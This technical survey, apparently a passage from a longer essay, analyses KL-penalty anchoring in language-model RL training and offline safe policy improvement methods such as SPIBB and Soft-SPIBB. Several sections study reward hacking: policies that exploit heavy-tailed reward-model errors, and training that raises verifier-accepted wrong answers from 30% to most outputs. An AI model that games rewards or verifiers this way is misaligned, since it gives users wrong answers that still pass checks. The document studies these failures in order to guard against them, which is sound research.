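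Because the bound grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, weighting by data counts may have limited benefit. Suppose the bound held for each prompt separately, with $n$ relevant comparisons in place of $pM$. The limit on divergence would be 9.9 for a prompt with 10,000 relevant comparisons, 5.3 for one with 100, and 1.9 for one with three. Under a uniform limit of 7.6, Gao and colleagues' curve implies that the first two prompts would each lose at most 2% of the achievable gain, while the third would lose 37%. This is a rough extrapolation, since it combines two laws that describe averages and treats a theoretical ceiling as the best stopping point. Still, it suggests that a coefficient based on counts would help mainly where there are almost no data, and that the difference between good and very good coverage hardly matters.

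### When no penalty is tight enough

Even keeping a policy very close to the reference does not protect against some reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as true utility plus an error. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, with no more true utility than the reference policy.

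The construction raises the total probability of all responses that score above a very high threshold to some small value. Suppose the reference policy produces a score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. At a threshold of one million, that probability is $10^{-18}$. A policy that raises it to one in 10,000 increases the average score by about 150, because these responses all score above one million. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.003, because the policy is otherwise unchanged. If true utility has a normal distribution under the reference policy, that divergence can raise its average by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

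Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, true utility grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. Under heavy tails, by contrast, no positive limit $\delta(x)$ or finite coefficient $\beta(x)$ is safe, even one set very strictly because data are sparse. A bounded reward removes the problem, and a designer can impose one without estimating coverage, but the bound also hides real differences among very good or very bad outcomes.

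Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The scores that the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring but limited. The search couldn't cover the space of possible texts, and the generated texts started from five random tokens, so they provide little evidence about how the tails vary across real prompts.

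If tails are light, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think that errors depend on utility, so that responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad. Independence can also fail in a milder way that bears on coverage. In an example adapted from theirs, utility has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses perfectly when their utility is above 1 or below −1, but adds an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling responses. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling responses, because only they have large enough errors. However high the score threshold, the average utility of the responses that reach it never rises above about 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1 because better middling responses need smaller errors to reach a given score.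 A penalty that varied only by prompt couldn't separate the accurate scores from the noisy ones in this example, since both belong to the same prompt.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers have stopped using the penalty on tasks where a program can check answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, cite four training pipelines that omit it, including DAPO and two that train models to locate buttons and fields on a screen. *GUI-Libra* is a training recipe for agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots, and Yang and colleagues report that the penalty is crucial for these agents.

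Their explanation is that a program can only partly check an agent's actions. The training data record one demonstrated action at each step, such as tapping a search icon, so an agent that reaches the same result through a menu gets no credit. A reward of 1 is therefore reliable, but a reward of 0 may mean either a mistake or a valid action that the data don't include. Errors also accumulate, because one wrong tap leads to screens that the demonstrations never showed.

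Yang and colleagues formalise this with a lower bound on the probability of completing a task of at most $H$ steps:

$$\text{success}\;\ge\;1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta).$$

$M$ is the policy's average probability of choosing the demonstrated action, and $\eta$ is its average probability of choosing another valid one. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a screen and how often that screen occurs in the demonstrations. Developers can measure $M$ offline but not $\eta$ or $C$, so $M$ predicts success only if the other two stay under control. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$ on every screen, then

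$$C\le C_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho},\qquad \eta\le\delta+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2},$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of the rarest screen in the data and $\delta$ is the reference policy's average probability of departing from the demonstration. These bounds give a reason for the penalty but no practical guarantee. With 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a rarest screen that makes up one in 10,000, the bound on $C$ grows by about 28,000, which leaves the lower bound on success far below zero.

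Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 81,000 demonstrated steps with written reasoning, then ran GRPO on 40,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 30.4% to 42.6% on the AndroidWorld phone tasks, from 15.3% to 26.6% on the websites of WebArena-Lite-v2, and from 19.3% to 28.0% on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. Those gains come from the whole recipe, including new data and a changed supervised stage, so they don't measure the penalty's contribution. Yang and colleagues make a narrower claim for the penalty itself, that it made offline accuracy a better predictor of success in live use.

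The contrast with mathematics is consistent with the idea that a model needs anchoring when its reward is doubtful but not when it is reliable. It is only weak evidence for coverage-weighted anchoring, however, because the two settings differ in other ways. Phone tasks have many steps, while mathematics problems in these pipelines have one. *DAPO* also dropped the penalty because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, whatever the quality of the reward. And the rewards in *GUI-Libra* are doubtful in an unusual way, because they underrate good responses, whereas the danger with thin preference data is that a reward model may overrate bad ones.

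The small coefficient, 0.001, is a further reason for doubt. At that value, an increase of 0.01 in expected reward offsets the penalty for 10 units of KL divergence, so the penalty places almost no limit on how far the optimal policy can move to increase reward. If the penalty helped, it probably did so by limiting drift that did not increase the reward, on screens where the reward gave little direction.

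Yang and colleagues kept the penalty uniform but made another part of their training depend on reliability. For each screen, they sampled eight actions and counted how many matched the demonstration. When few did, they weakened the updates that push the policy away from unmatched actions, reasoning that some of those actions were probably valid. This resembles shrinking the doubtful rewards while leaving $\beta$ unchanged. The method improved results in some settings but was sensitive to its hyperparameters.

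### How far, but not in which direction

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when a verifier, a program that checks responses, gives only 1 or 0, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls to zero. The filtered model is the reference policy with every rejected response removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Without a penalty, all policies that produce only accepted responses score equally well, including one that always repeats the same answer. Even a tiny penalty makes the filtered model the best of these policies.

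Real networks may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which a verifier accepts when the first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so its choice of the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained policy gives 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one symbol, while the filtered model gives about half of its probability to the other six accepted sequences. At $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy gives 97% to a single sequence. This collapse occurs even though the verifier is perfect, which is a reason not to let $\beta(x)$ fall close to zero even where the evidence about rewards is excellent.

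The filtered model also keeps any wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and their share of accepted responses is the same as under the reference policy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that training can make this share much larger. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The initial supervised data were 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier would accept, and 40% rejected ones. A filtered model of that mixture would be correct half the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

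Moya and colleagues attribute such collapses to shared parameters. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more, for instance when copying the hint is simpler than applying the rules. As accepted errors become more common, they contribute more to the next update.

Moya and colleagues prove that a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ limits the damage from training. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference policy, with an initial acceptance rate $p_0$, the KL divergence never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$, and the probability of accepted errors never changes by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $p_0=0.6$, these bounds guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points only if $\beta$ is at least 20, and at $\beta=20$ the optimal policy raises acceptance only from 60% to 61%.

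The penalty also does not influence which accepted responses gain probability. Suppose the correct responses and the accepted errors were swapped, so that every accepted response that was right became wrong and vice versa. The verifier's rewards, the reference policy and the penalty would all stay the same, so training would follow the same path. Any run that reduces accepted errors in the original case would therefore reduce correct responses in the swapped one. A penalty coefficient that varies by prompt has the same limitation.

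Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to push the policy away from known errors. After this, 95.2% of the test responses were correct, compared with 97.2% when every accepted response was checked. The task is artificial and its checks were free of error, but the comparison is a fair challenge to coverage-weighted anchoring. Someone with evidence about where a reward is wrong may do better to correct the reward than to strengthen the anchoring.

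Purely random errors are much less harmful. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier that sometimes flips its verdict at random. If the verifier is more likely to accept a correct response than a wrong one, training still converges on correct responses, only more slowly. Training makes the model worse if the verifier is more likely to accept wrong responses. Their experiments on Python programming, with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and artificial noise, showed the same switch from improvement to decline.

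Moya and colleagues' verifier passed that test before training, accepting all of the correct responses in the initial mixture and 43% of the wrong ones. But it accepted the same wrong responses every time. Training removed the wrong responses it rejected and left the ones it accepted, so its error rate on the policy's own output rose. A reliability estimate made before training would not have reflected this increase, and a coefficient based on that estimate would have been too low.

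### Where the divergence goes

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against a divergence averaged over prompts, which conceals how unevenly a uniform coefficient may distribute it. For binary rewards, Dymetman's formulas allow the distribution to be calculated. If the reference policy passes the verifier with probability $A$ and the optimal policy with probability $\mu$, the divergence is

$$\mu\log\frac{\mu}{A}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-A}.$$

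The table applies this to four prompts at two values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy passes almost every time on all four.

| Reference pass rate | Pass rate at $\beta=0.455$ | KL at $\beta=0.455$ | KL at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.11 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

With the larger coefficient, the policy moves most on prompts of medium difficulty. With the smaller one, it moves most on the hardest prompts, where the divergence is more than 40 times that on the easiest. These results are calculated for an ideal optimum, and a training run with shared weights may distribute its movement differently.

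A verifier's mistakes also matter most on the hardest prompts. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect responses on every prompt. Where the reference policy is right 90% of the time, about one accepted response in 900 is wrong. Where it is right 1% of the time, about half are wrong. With a small uniform coefficient, the policy therefore moves most on the prompts where an accepted response is least likely to be correct.

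Whether this justifies a higher coefficient on hard prompts depends on how harmful the wrong answers are. Moving to the filtered model on the hardest prompt raises the rate of correct answers from 1% to 50%. If the errors the verifier accepts are no worse than the rejected errors they replace, the policy should move as far as it can, even though the verifier is unreliable. If they are worse, because they also deceive users, a high coefficient may be worth the lost correct answers.

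Best-of-$n$ sampling produces a divergence of about $\log n-(n-1)/n$ on every prompt, however widely the scores vary, so it resembles an equal limit $\delta$ more than an equal coefficient. Aouad and colleagues tested their data law with best-of-$n$ and with the policy that is optimal for a uniform coefficient. For the smallest proxy, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-$n$ and 99.1% under the uniform coefficient. Those figures measure how well the law fits, so they don't show which way of distributing the divergence gives more gold reward at the same average divergence.

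## Offline reinforcement learning with constraints that depend on the data

None of the experiments described so far kept the policy closer to the reference policy on prompts with less data. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have tested that idea since 2017, mostly on small grids, simulated vehicles and robot arms. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try anything new. The record lists each state, the action taken, the reward received and the state that followed. The policy that made those decisions is called the behaviour policy. Engineers use offline reinforcement learning for systems such as gas turbines, where trying untested actions could be dangerous.

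The simplest method assumes the averages in the dataset are correct and computes the best policy for the environment they describe. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows why this fails. Even a large dataset contains some actions only once or twice. If one of them happened to turn out well, the computed policy takes it every time, overoptimizing the averages just as a policy can overoptimize a reward model.

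Safe policy improvement is the goal of finding a new policy that is very unlikely to be much worse than an existing one, the baseline. Formally,

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\rho$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi_b$ is the baseline, $\zeta$ is the tolerated loss and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Each further step into the future reduces a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The baseline has the same role as the reference policy in a language model's training, except that it is usually also the behaviour policy that produced the data.

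### SPIBB: copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues first released safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) in 2017. The algorithm counts how often each pair of a state $x$ and an action $a$ occurs in the data. If the count $N(x,a)$ is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the algorithm moves the baseline's total probability for the remaining actions to the one with the highest estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

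Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) give an example with one state and four actions in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. The baseline takes the actions with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The data contain too few examples of the first and fourth actions, so SPIBB leaves them at 10% and 20%, even though the fourth has the highest estimated value. It gives the other 70% to the third action. A variant of SPIBB lets the policy take poorly covered actions less often than the baseline but not more often, so it also moves the first action's 10% to the third.

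SPIBB meets the safety criterion with

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}-\big[\hat\rho(\pi)-\hat\rho(\pi_b)\big],\qquad L=|\mathcal X|\log 2+\log\big(2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|/\delta\big).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat\rho$ is performance in the environment estimated from the data. The first term is the risk from estimation error, and quadrupling the threshold halves it. The bracketed term is the improvement estimated from the data, which offsets the risk. An earlier theorem gave a similar bound only if every pair in the data had a high count, which almost never happens. SPIBB needs a high count only for the actions whose probabilities it changes.

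Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and recorded the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%. Learning from the raw averages improved on the baseline in a typical run but often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in its worst runs, except in a few settings that combined a low threshold with only ten trajectories. The best competitor, RaMDP, subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$ from each reward. At $\kappa=0.003$ it matched SPIBB on average but had some very bad runs. At 0.004 or above, the agent stopped trying to reach the goal, and at 0.002 or below, it behaved as if there were no penalty.

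The guarantee is too weak to explain this record. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) calculates the threshold the guarantee requires on Wet Chicken, a task with 25 states and five actions in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall. To be 95% sure of losing no more than 8 points against the baseline, SPIBB would need about 1.8 million examples of a state-action pair before changing the baseline's probability for that pair, though the formula gives closer to 2.1 million. Even that is a poor guarantee, because a policy 8 points below the baseline would score about 21.5, and acting at random scores 20.7. A threshold of 7 worked best in the paper's experiments. SPIBB's safety in practice is therefore an experimental finding, and the theorem explains the form of the rule better than the choice of threshold.

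### Soft-SPIBB: a budget for doubtful changes

A hard threshold treats an action with nine examples as unknown and one with ten as known. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced it in 2019 with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big|\le\epsilon,\qquad e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\log\frac{2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}.$$

The error $e(x,a)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so moving a given amount of probability to or from an action counts half as much toward the limit on policy change when the data contain four times as many examples of that action. Nadjahi and colleagues contrast this with PPO and similar algorithms, whose limits on policy change don't depend on the number of examples behind each change.

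Suppose a state has three actions. The baseline's probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the errors are (0.05, 0.1, 0.5), the estimated values are (0.5, 0.6, 0.8) and $\epsilon$ is 0.03. With the simpler formula $e=1/\sqrt N$, which Nadjahi and colleagues used in their neural-network experiments, these errors correspond to 400, 100 and 4 examples. Moving one unit of probability from the first action to the second raises the estimated value by 0.1 and uses $0.05+0.1=0.15$ units of budget, a gain of 0.67 per unit of budget. Moving it from the first to the third raises the estimated value by 0.3 but uses 0.55 units, a gain of 0.55 per unit. The best policy therefore uses the whole budget to move $0.03/0.15=0.2$ of probability from the first action to the second, which gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

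The table compares this result with other rules. The last column is calculated for the worst errors the bounds allow, where every action that gained probability was overrated and every action that lost probability was underrated.

| Rule | New policy | Estimated gain | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: take the highest estimate | (0, 0, 1) | 0.23 | −0.285 |
| Uniform: move 0.2, ignoring errors | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.06 | −0.05 |
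| SPIBB with a threshold of 50 | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| Soft budget, $\epsilon=0.03$ | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Subtract each error, then take the highest | (0, 1, 0) | 0.03 | −0.105 |

The greedy rule puts all the probability on the action with four examples. The uniform rule triples that action's probability. The soft budget does not change it, but also has the smallest estimated gain, so a fair comparison should hold the risk fixed. To keep its worst case at −0.01, the uniform rule could move only 0.04 of the probability, for an estimated gain of 0.012. The soft budget has an estimated gain of 0.02 at the same risk. With $\epsilon=0.075$, the soft budget gives the same policy as the hard threshold.

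Subtracting the errors from the values also leads to a well-tested action, but its worst case is much worse than the soft budget's because it moves probability away from the third action, which might be excellent. The budget penalizes any change in the probability of a poorly understood action, whereas the subtraction discourages taking such an action at all. A designer who wants to avoid doing worse than the reference policy should prefer the budget, and one who wants to avoid poorly understood responses should prefer the subtraction.

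Nadjahi and colleagues gave two guarantees. The stronger one applies when the new policy's actions are, on average, at least as good as the baseline's in every state, according to the estimated values of the baseline. The loss is then at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability $1-\delta$. With $\epsilon=0.03$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this limit is $0.6V_{\max}$, because small losses add up over many steps. A single round of improvement satisfies the condition, but the full algorithm runs many rounds and may violate it. They proved a weaker bound for the full algorithm, under the additional assumption that the average error at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one.

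Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails even in very simple environments. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to any of $n$ other states with equal chance. If the data contain $N$ visits to the first state, each successor has about $N/n$ visits, so the error at each successor is larger than at the first state by a factor of $\sqrt n$. For any discount factor above 0.71, two successors are enough to break the assumption. They also searched randomly generated environments and found none that satisfied it with a discount factor above 0.6. The stronger guarantee also needed a repair, which they made by estimating values from the total rewards observed after each action. Their repaired algorithm is provably safe but makes little use of small datasets. On Wet Chicken, with the bound again set at 8 points, its worst 1% of runs averaged 29.7 after 10,000 recorded steps, compared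 with 29.5 for the baseline. After a million steps, they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter error formula that uses the observed variance. The best possible policy scores 43.1.

### How the methods performed

The experiments are more encouraging than the proofs. Nadjahi and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on random environments with 50 states and four actions. With a strong baseline, RaMDP and learning from the raw averages had the highest average scores but fell below the baseline in their worst runs. Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on average and in the worst runs. In its worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline, but only when the baseline was close to optimal and the data contained fewer than 20 trajectories.

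The second task was to fly a simulated helicopter towards one corner of a square. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so exact states never repeat. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a sum over recorded steps with the same action, giving more weight to steps whose states are closer to the current one. They combined the budget with a neural network that estimates values. The table gives average rewards over 300 training runs for three sizes of dataset, with the average of the worst 10% in brackets. The baseline scored 2.30 (1.59) on the same measures.

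| Method | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning | −0.91 (−1.00) | −0.72 (−1.00) | 0.22 (−1.00) |
| SPIBB | 2.74 (1.91) | 3.19 (2.37) | 3.39 (2.46) |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.72 (1.88) | 3.23 (2.38) | 3.61 (2.69) |

Adding a constraint improves the results much more than choosing between the hard and soft versions. None of these rows uses a well-tuned uniform constraint, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from varying the constraint with the data. The same objection applied to the two-prompt calculation for language models, where most of the benefit came from raising the uniform coefficient.

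Scholl and colleagues, a separate group, later compared nine algorithms over 10,000 runs on each of two tasks. Algorithms that lower the values of uncertain actions performed best on average, especially with plenty of data. Those that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. Within the SPIBB family, a soft version that limits only increases in an action's probability performed best, and the original hard-threshold methods performed worst. This soft version has no proof of safety, whereas Nadjahi and colleagues' stronger bound does.

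SPIBB is still in use. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both present it as a standard way to solve the safe improvement problem, and the 2025 paper states the same guarantee that the loss is bounded with high probability. Most offline research took a different approach. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that SPIBB needs a baseline in addition to the data, and reports that researchers turned to pessimism instead. This objection does not apply to developers of language models, who always have a baseline because they keep the reference policy and can query it.

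### When the baseline has to be estimated

In medicine and customer service, the record often shows what people did but not the policy that they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated the baseline from the data and used the estimate in SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB. In a finite environment, the estimate is the fraction of visits to a state in which the record shows each action. They proved that the possible loss against the true baseline then grows by

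$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded journeys, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step and $\delta'$ sets the confidence. Neither the threshold nor the budget appears in this term. A policy that copies the estimated baseline exactly still inherits every error in the estimate. The bound is also very loose. With 50 states, four actions, 2,000 journeys, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\delta'=0.05$, it adds about 16 in a task where total reward can't exceed 1.

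The measured loss in performance was much smaller. On the helicopter task with 3,000 recorded steps, the true baseline averaged 2.27 and a neural network trained to imitate it averaged only 1.47. Soft-SPIBB averaged 2.99 when it used the true baseline and beat that baseline in 99% of runs. When it used the imitation, it averaged 2.48 and beat the true baseline in 76% of runs. With 10,000 steps, the averages were 3.54 and 3.30, and it beat the true baseline in over 99% of runs in both cases.

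A supervised language model is an imitation of this type. Its developers know its probabilities exactly, so they don't need to estimate the reference policy. But a guarantee relative to the reference policy doesn't extend to the people it imitates, and tighter anchoring can't recover what the model failed to learn from them.

### Uneven behaviour and support constraints

SPIBB responds to differences in the amount of data. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies differences in how varied the recorded behaviour is from state to state. At a red light nearly all drivers stop, but when merging onto a motorway some do it well and many hesitate or take risks. Singh and colleagues call such data heteroskedastic. Most offline algorithms apply a distribution constraint, which penalizes the policy for giving actions different probabilities from those in the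 data, equally strongly in every state. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy stopping at red lights also keeps its merging close to the average driver's.

The researchers illustrate this with a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The data covered all parts of the maze about equally. In the hallways the behaviour policy always moved toward the goal, while in the rooms it chose the wrong direction 80% of the time. Two standard algorithms, AWR and CQL, failed at every constraint strength tested. With a strong constraint, both algorithms copied the bad behaviour in the rooms, and with a weak one they hit the walls of the hallways. The researchers' own method, CQL (ReDS), reached the goal 80% of the time.

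An exact KL penalty might not fail in this maze. The divergence is infinite if the learned policy gives any probability to an action that the behaviour policy never takes in a hallway, so even a tiny coefficient forbids that action while leaving the policy free to deviate in the rooms. AWR and CQL only approximate such a penalty, and the maze gave neighbouring cells similar inputs, which made errors in the estimated values more likely. The example is good evidence that uniform constraints fail in learned systems, but does not show that every uniform penalty must fail.

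CQL, or conservative Q-learning, works on the estimated values. It lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. The net reduction is

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid x)}-1\Big),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ is the same in every state. If the policy takes an action four times as often as the data do, its value falls by $3\alpha$. If the policy avoids a common but bad action, the reduction is negative, so that action's value rises and draws the policy back.

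CQL (ReDS) removes most of this pull. It trains a second distribution to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated values, and lowers their values too. The reduction becomes

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{2\pi_\beta(a\mid x)}+\frac{g(\pi(a\mid x))}{2}-1\Big),$$

where $g$ is large for actions that the policy rarely takes and small for those it favours. The policy can now abandon the common bad action, and it still can't use actions that never occur in the data. This approximates a support constraint, which forbids actions outside the data but leaves the policy free to choose among those inside. The approximation is rough, since half of the original charge for departing from the behaviour policy remains.

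To measure unevenness, Singh and colleagues define the differential concentrability of a policy as

$$C_{\mathrm{diff}}^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{x_1,x_2\sim d^\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(x_1)}{\mu(x_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(x_2)}{\mu(x_2)}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $D(x)$ is the divergence from the behaviour policy in state $x$, $\mu(x)$ is that state's share of the data and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits. Suppose a policy faces the egg question and the grazing licence equally often, with a divergence of 1 on each, but 99% of the data concern eggs. The coefficient is then about 40. It falls to zero if the divergence on the licence question is 99 times smaller than on the egg question, in proportion to the data. The measure therefore favours the kind of allocation that coverage-weighted anchoring aims for. A low value is not proof of safety, however, because a policy that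 moves much too far everywhere can also score zero if it does so in proportion.

Singh and colleagues prove that when this coefficient is large, no single $\alpha$ guarantees both safety and much improvement. A small $\alpha$ can't meet a strict safety requirement, and raising $\alpha$ lowers the most the policy can improve.

They also built new datasets to test the method. In some, a simulated four-legged robot crosses medium and large mazes, and its behaviour is either noisier in some regions than others or biased toward certain routes. In others, a robot arm uses camera images to place objects in trays or sort them into bins. The table lists success rates in percent and the spread in divergence, which is the standard deviation of $D(x)$ across states.

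| Dataset | Spread | CQL | CQL (ReDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Medium maze, noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

The method helped where the spread was large and made little difference or slightly hurt performance where it was small. It also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with data from two or five different players' policies. The spread on the standard maze datasets of D4RL, a widely used benchmark, was only about 2. Singh and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier researchers, who relied on D4RL, saw no need for support constraints. A benchmark without unevenness can't show the benefit of adapting to it, and neither can a language-model test in which every prompt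 has similar coverage.

These results warrant caution because the researchers designed the uneven datasets themselves, ran the maze tests with only three random seeds, and chose each method's best checkpoint by its performance in the real environment, which a developer working offline can't do. On six standard D4RL walking and running tasks, CQL (ReDS) scored a total of 550 against 524 for CQL, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to unevenness. The spread in the table leaves out $\mu(x)$, which is hard to estimate when states are continuous. The experiments therefore test adaptation to varied behaviour but provide little evidence about adaptation to the amount of data.

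### What carries over to language models

Some parts of the theory become easier for language models. If a whole response counts as one action, there are no later states, so errors can't build up over many steps. Soft-SPIBB's stronger guarantee then limits the loss to $\epsilon V_{\max}$ without the assumption that Scholl and colleagues refuted. (If each token counts as an action, the assumption fails badly, because text branches at every token and each continuation has fewer examples than the text before it.) The developer also knows the transitions exactly, since each new token is just added to the text, so only the rewards are uncertain.

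However, the counts are almost useless because $N(x,y)$ is nearly always 0 or 1. People rarely write the same prompt twice, and a model almost never produces the same long response twice. Even with a single prompt, two possible responses and $\delta=0.05$, one example gives an error of almost $3V_{\max}$, which is more than the full range of possible values. The error grows slowly with the number of possible responses, which appears inside a logarithm. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, reducing the error to $0.1V_{\max}$ would take about 220,000 examples of each response, but no response has even ten.

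Applied literally, SPIBB would also stop training almost completely, because it can move only the probability that the baseline gives to well-tested actions. A 100-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about $10^{-22}$ under the reference policy. Even if labelers had thoroughly tested a thousand such responses to the egg question, SPIBB could move only about $10^{-19}$ of the probability. The variant that lets the policy abandon doubtful actions would allow too much change. It could move all the probability from untested responses to the best of the thousand, so the model would just repeat one labelled answer.

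A usable rule has to let evidence about one response count for similar ones. The helicopter experiments did this using distances between positions and speeds, and Laroche and colleagues chose that task because distance made sense there. Two answers about a grazing licence have no such obvious distance between them, and changing one word can reverse the meaning. Simão and colleagues named the lack of reliable uncertainty estimates as the main limitation of SPIBB methods, and warned that the estimates developed for exploration were not robust enough for safety. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the counts with disagreement among an ensemble of networks. It estimates uncertainty for each state rather than each action, much like a coefficient $\beta(x)$.

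Support constraints raise a different problem. In the maze, varied behaviour in a room meant that the data contained the results of many actions there, so it was reasonable to give the policy more freedom. A language model's reference policy may produce many different answers about the licence even though no labeler has judged any of them. In that case the variety is not evidence about quality, and loosening the constraint there would do the opposite of coverage-weighted anchoring. A strict support constraint relative to the reference policy would also have no effect, because a standard language model gives every token some probability. The relevant support is that of the preference data, which, with exact matching, consists only of the responses that labelers saw.

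SPIBB's theory also assumes that the baseline collected the data. In language-model training, the labelled responses often come from earlier models, other companies' models or people. Laroche and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch by collecting the grid data with random actions while keeping the same baseline. SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 journeys or fewer. The variant that may abandon doubtful actions lost its advantage, because that advantage came from the behaviour policy's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. These results are only mildly reassuring for language models, because random behaviour soon covers all 100 of the grid's state-action pairs, whereas preference data from another model may cover hardly any of the responses that the reference policy tends to give.

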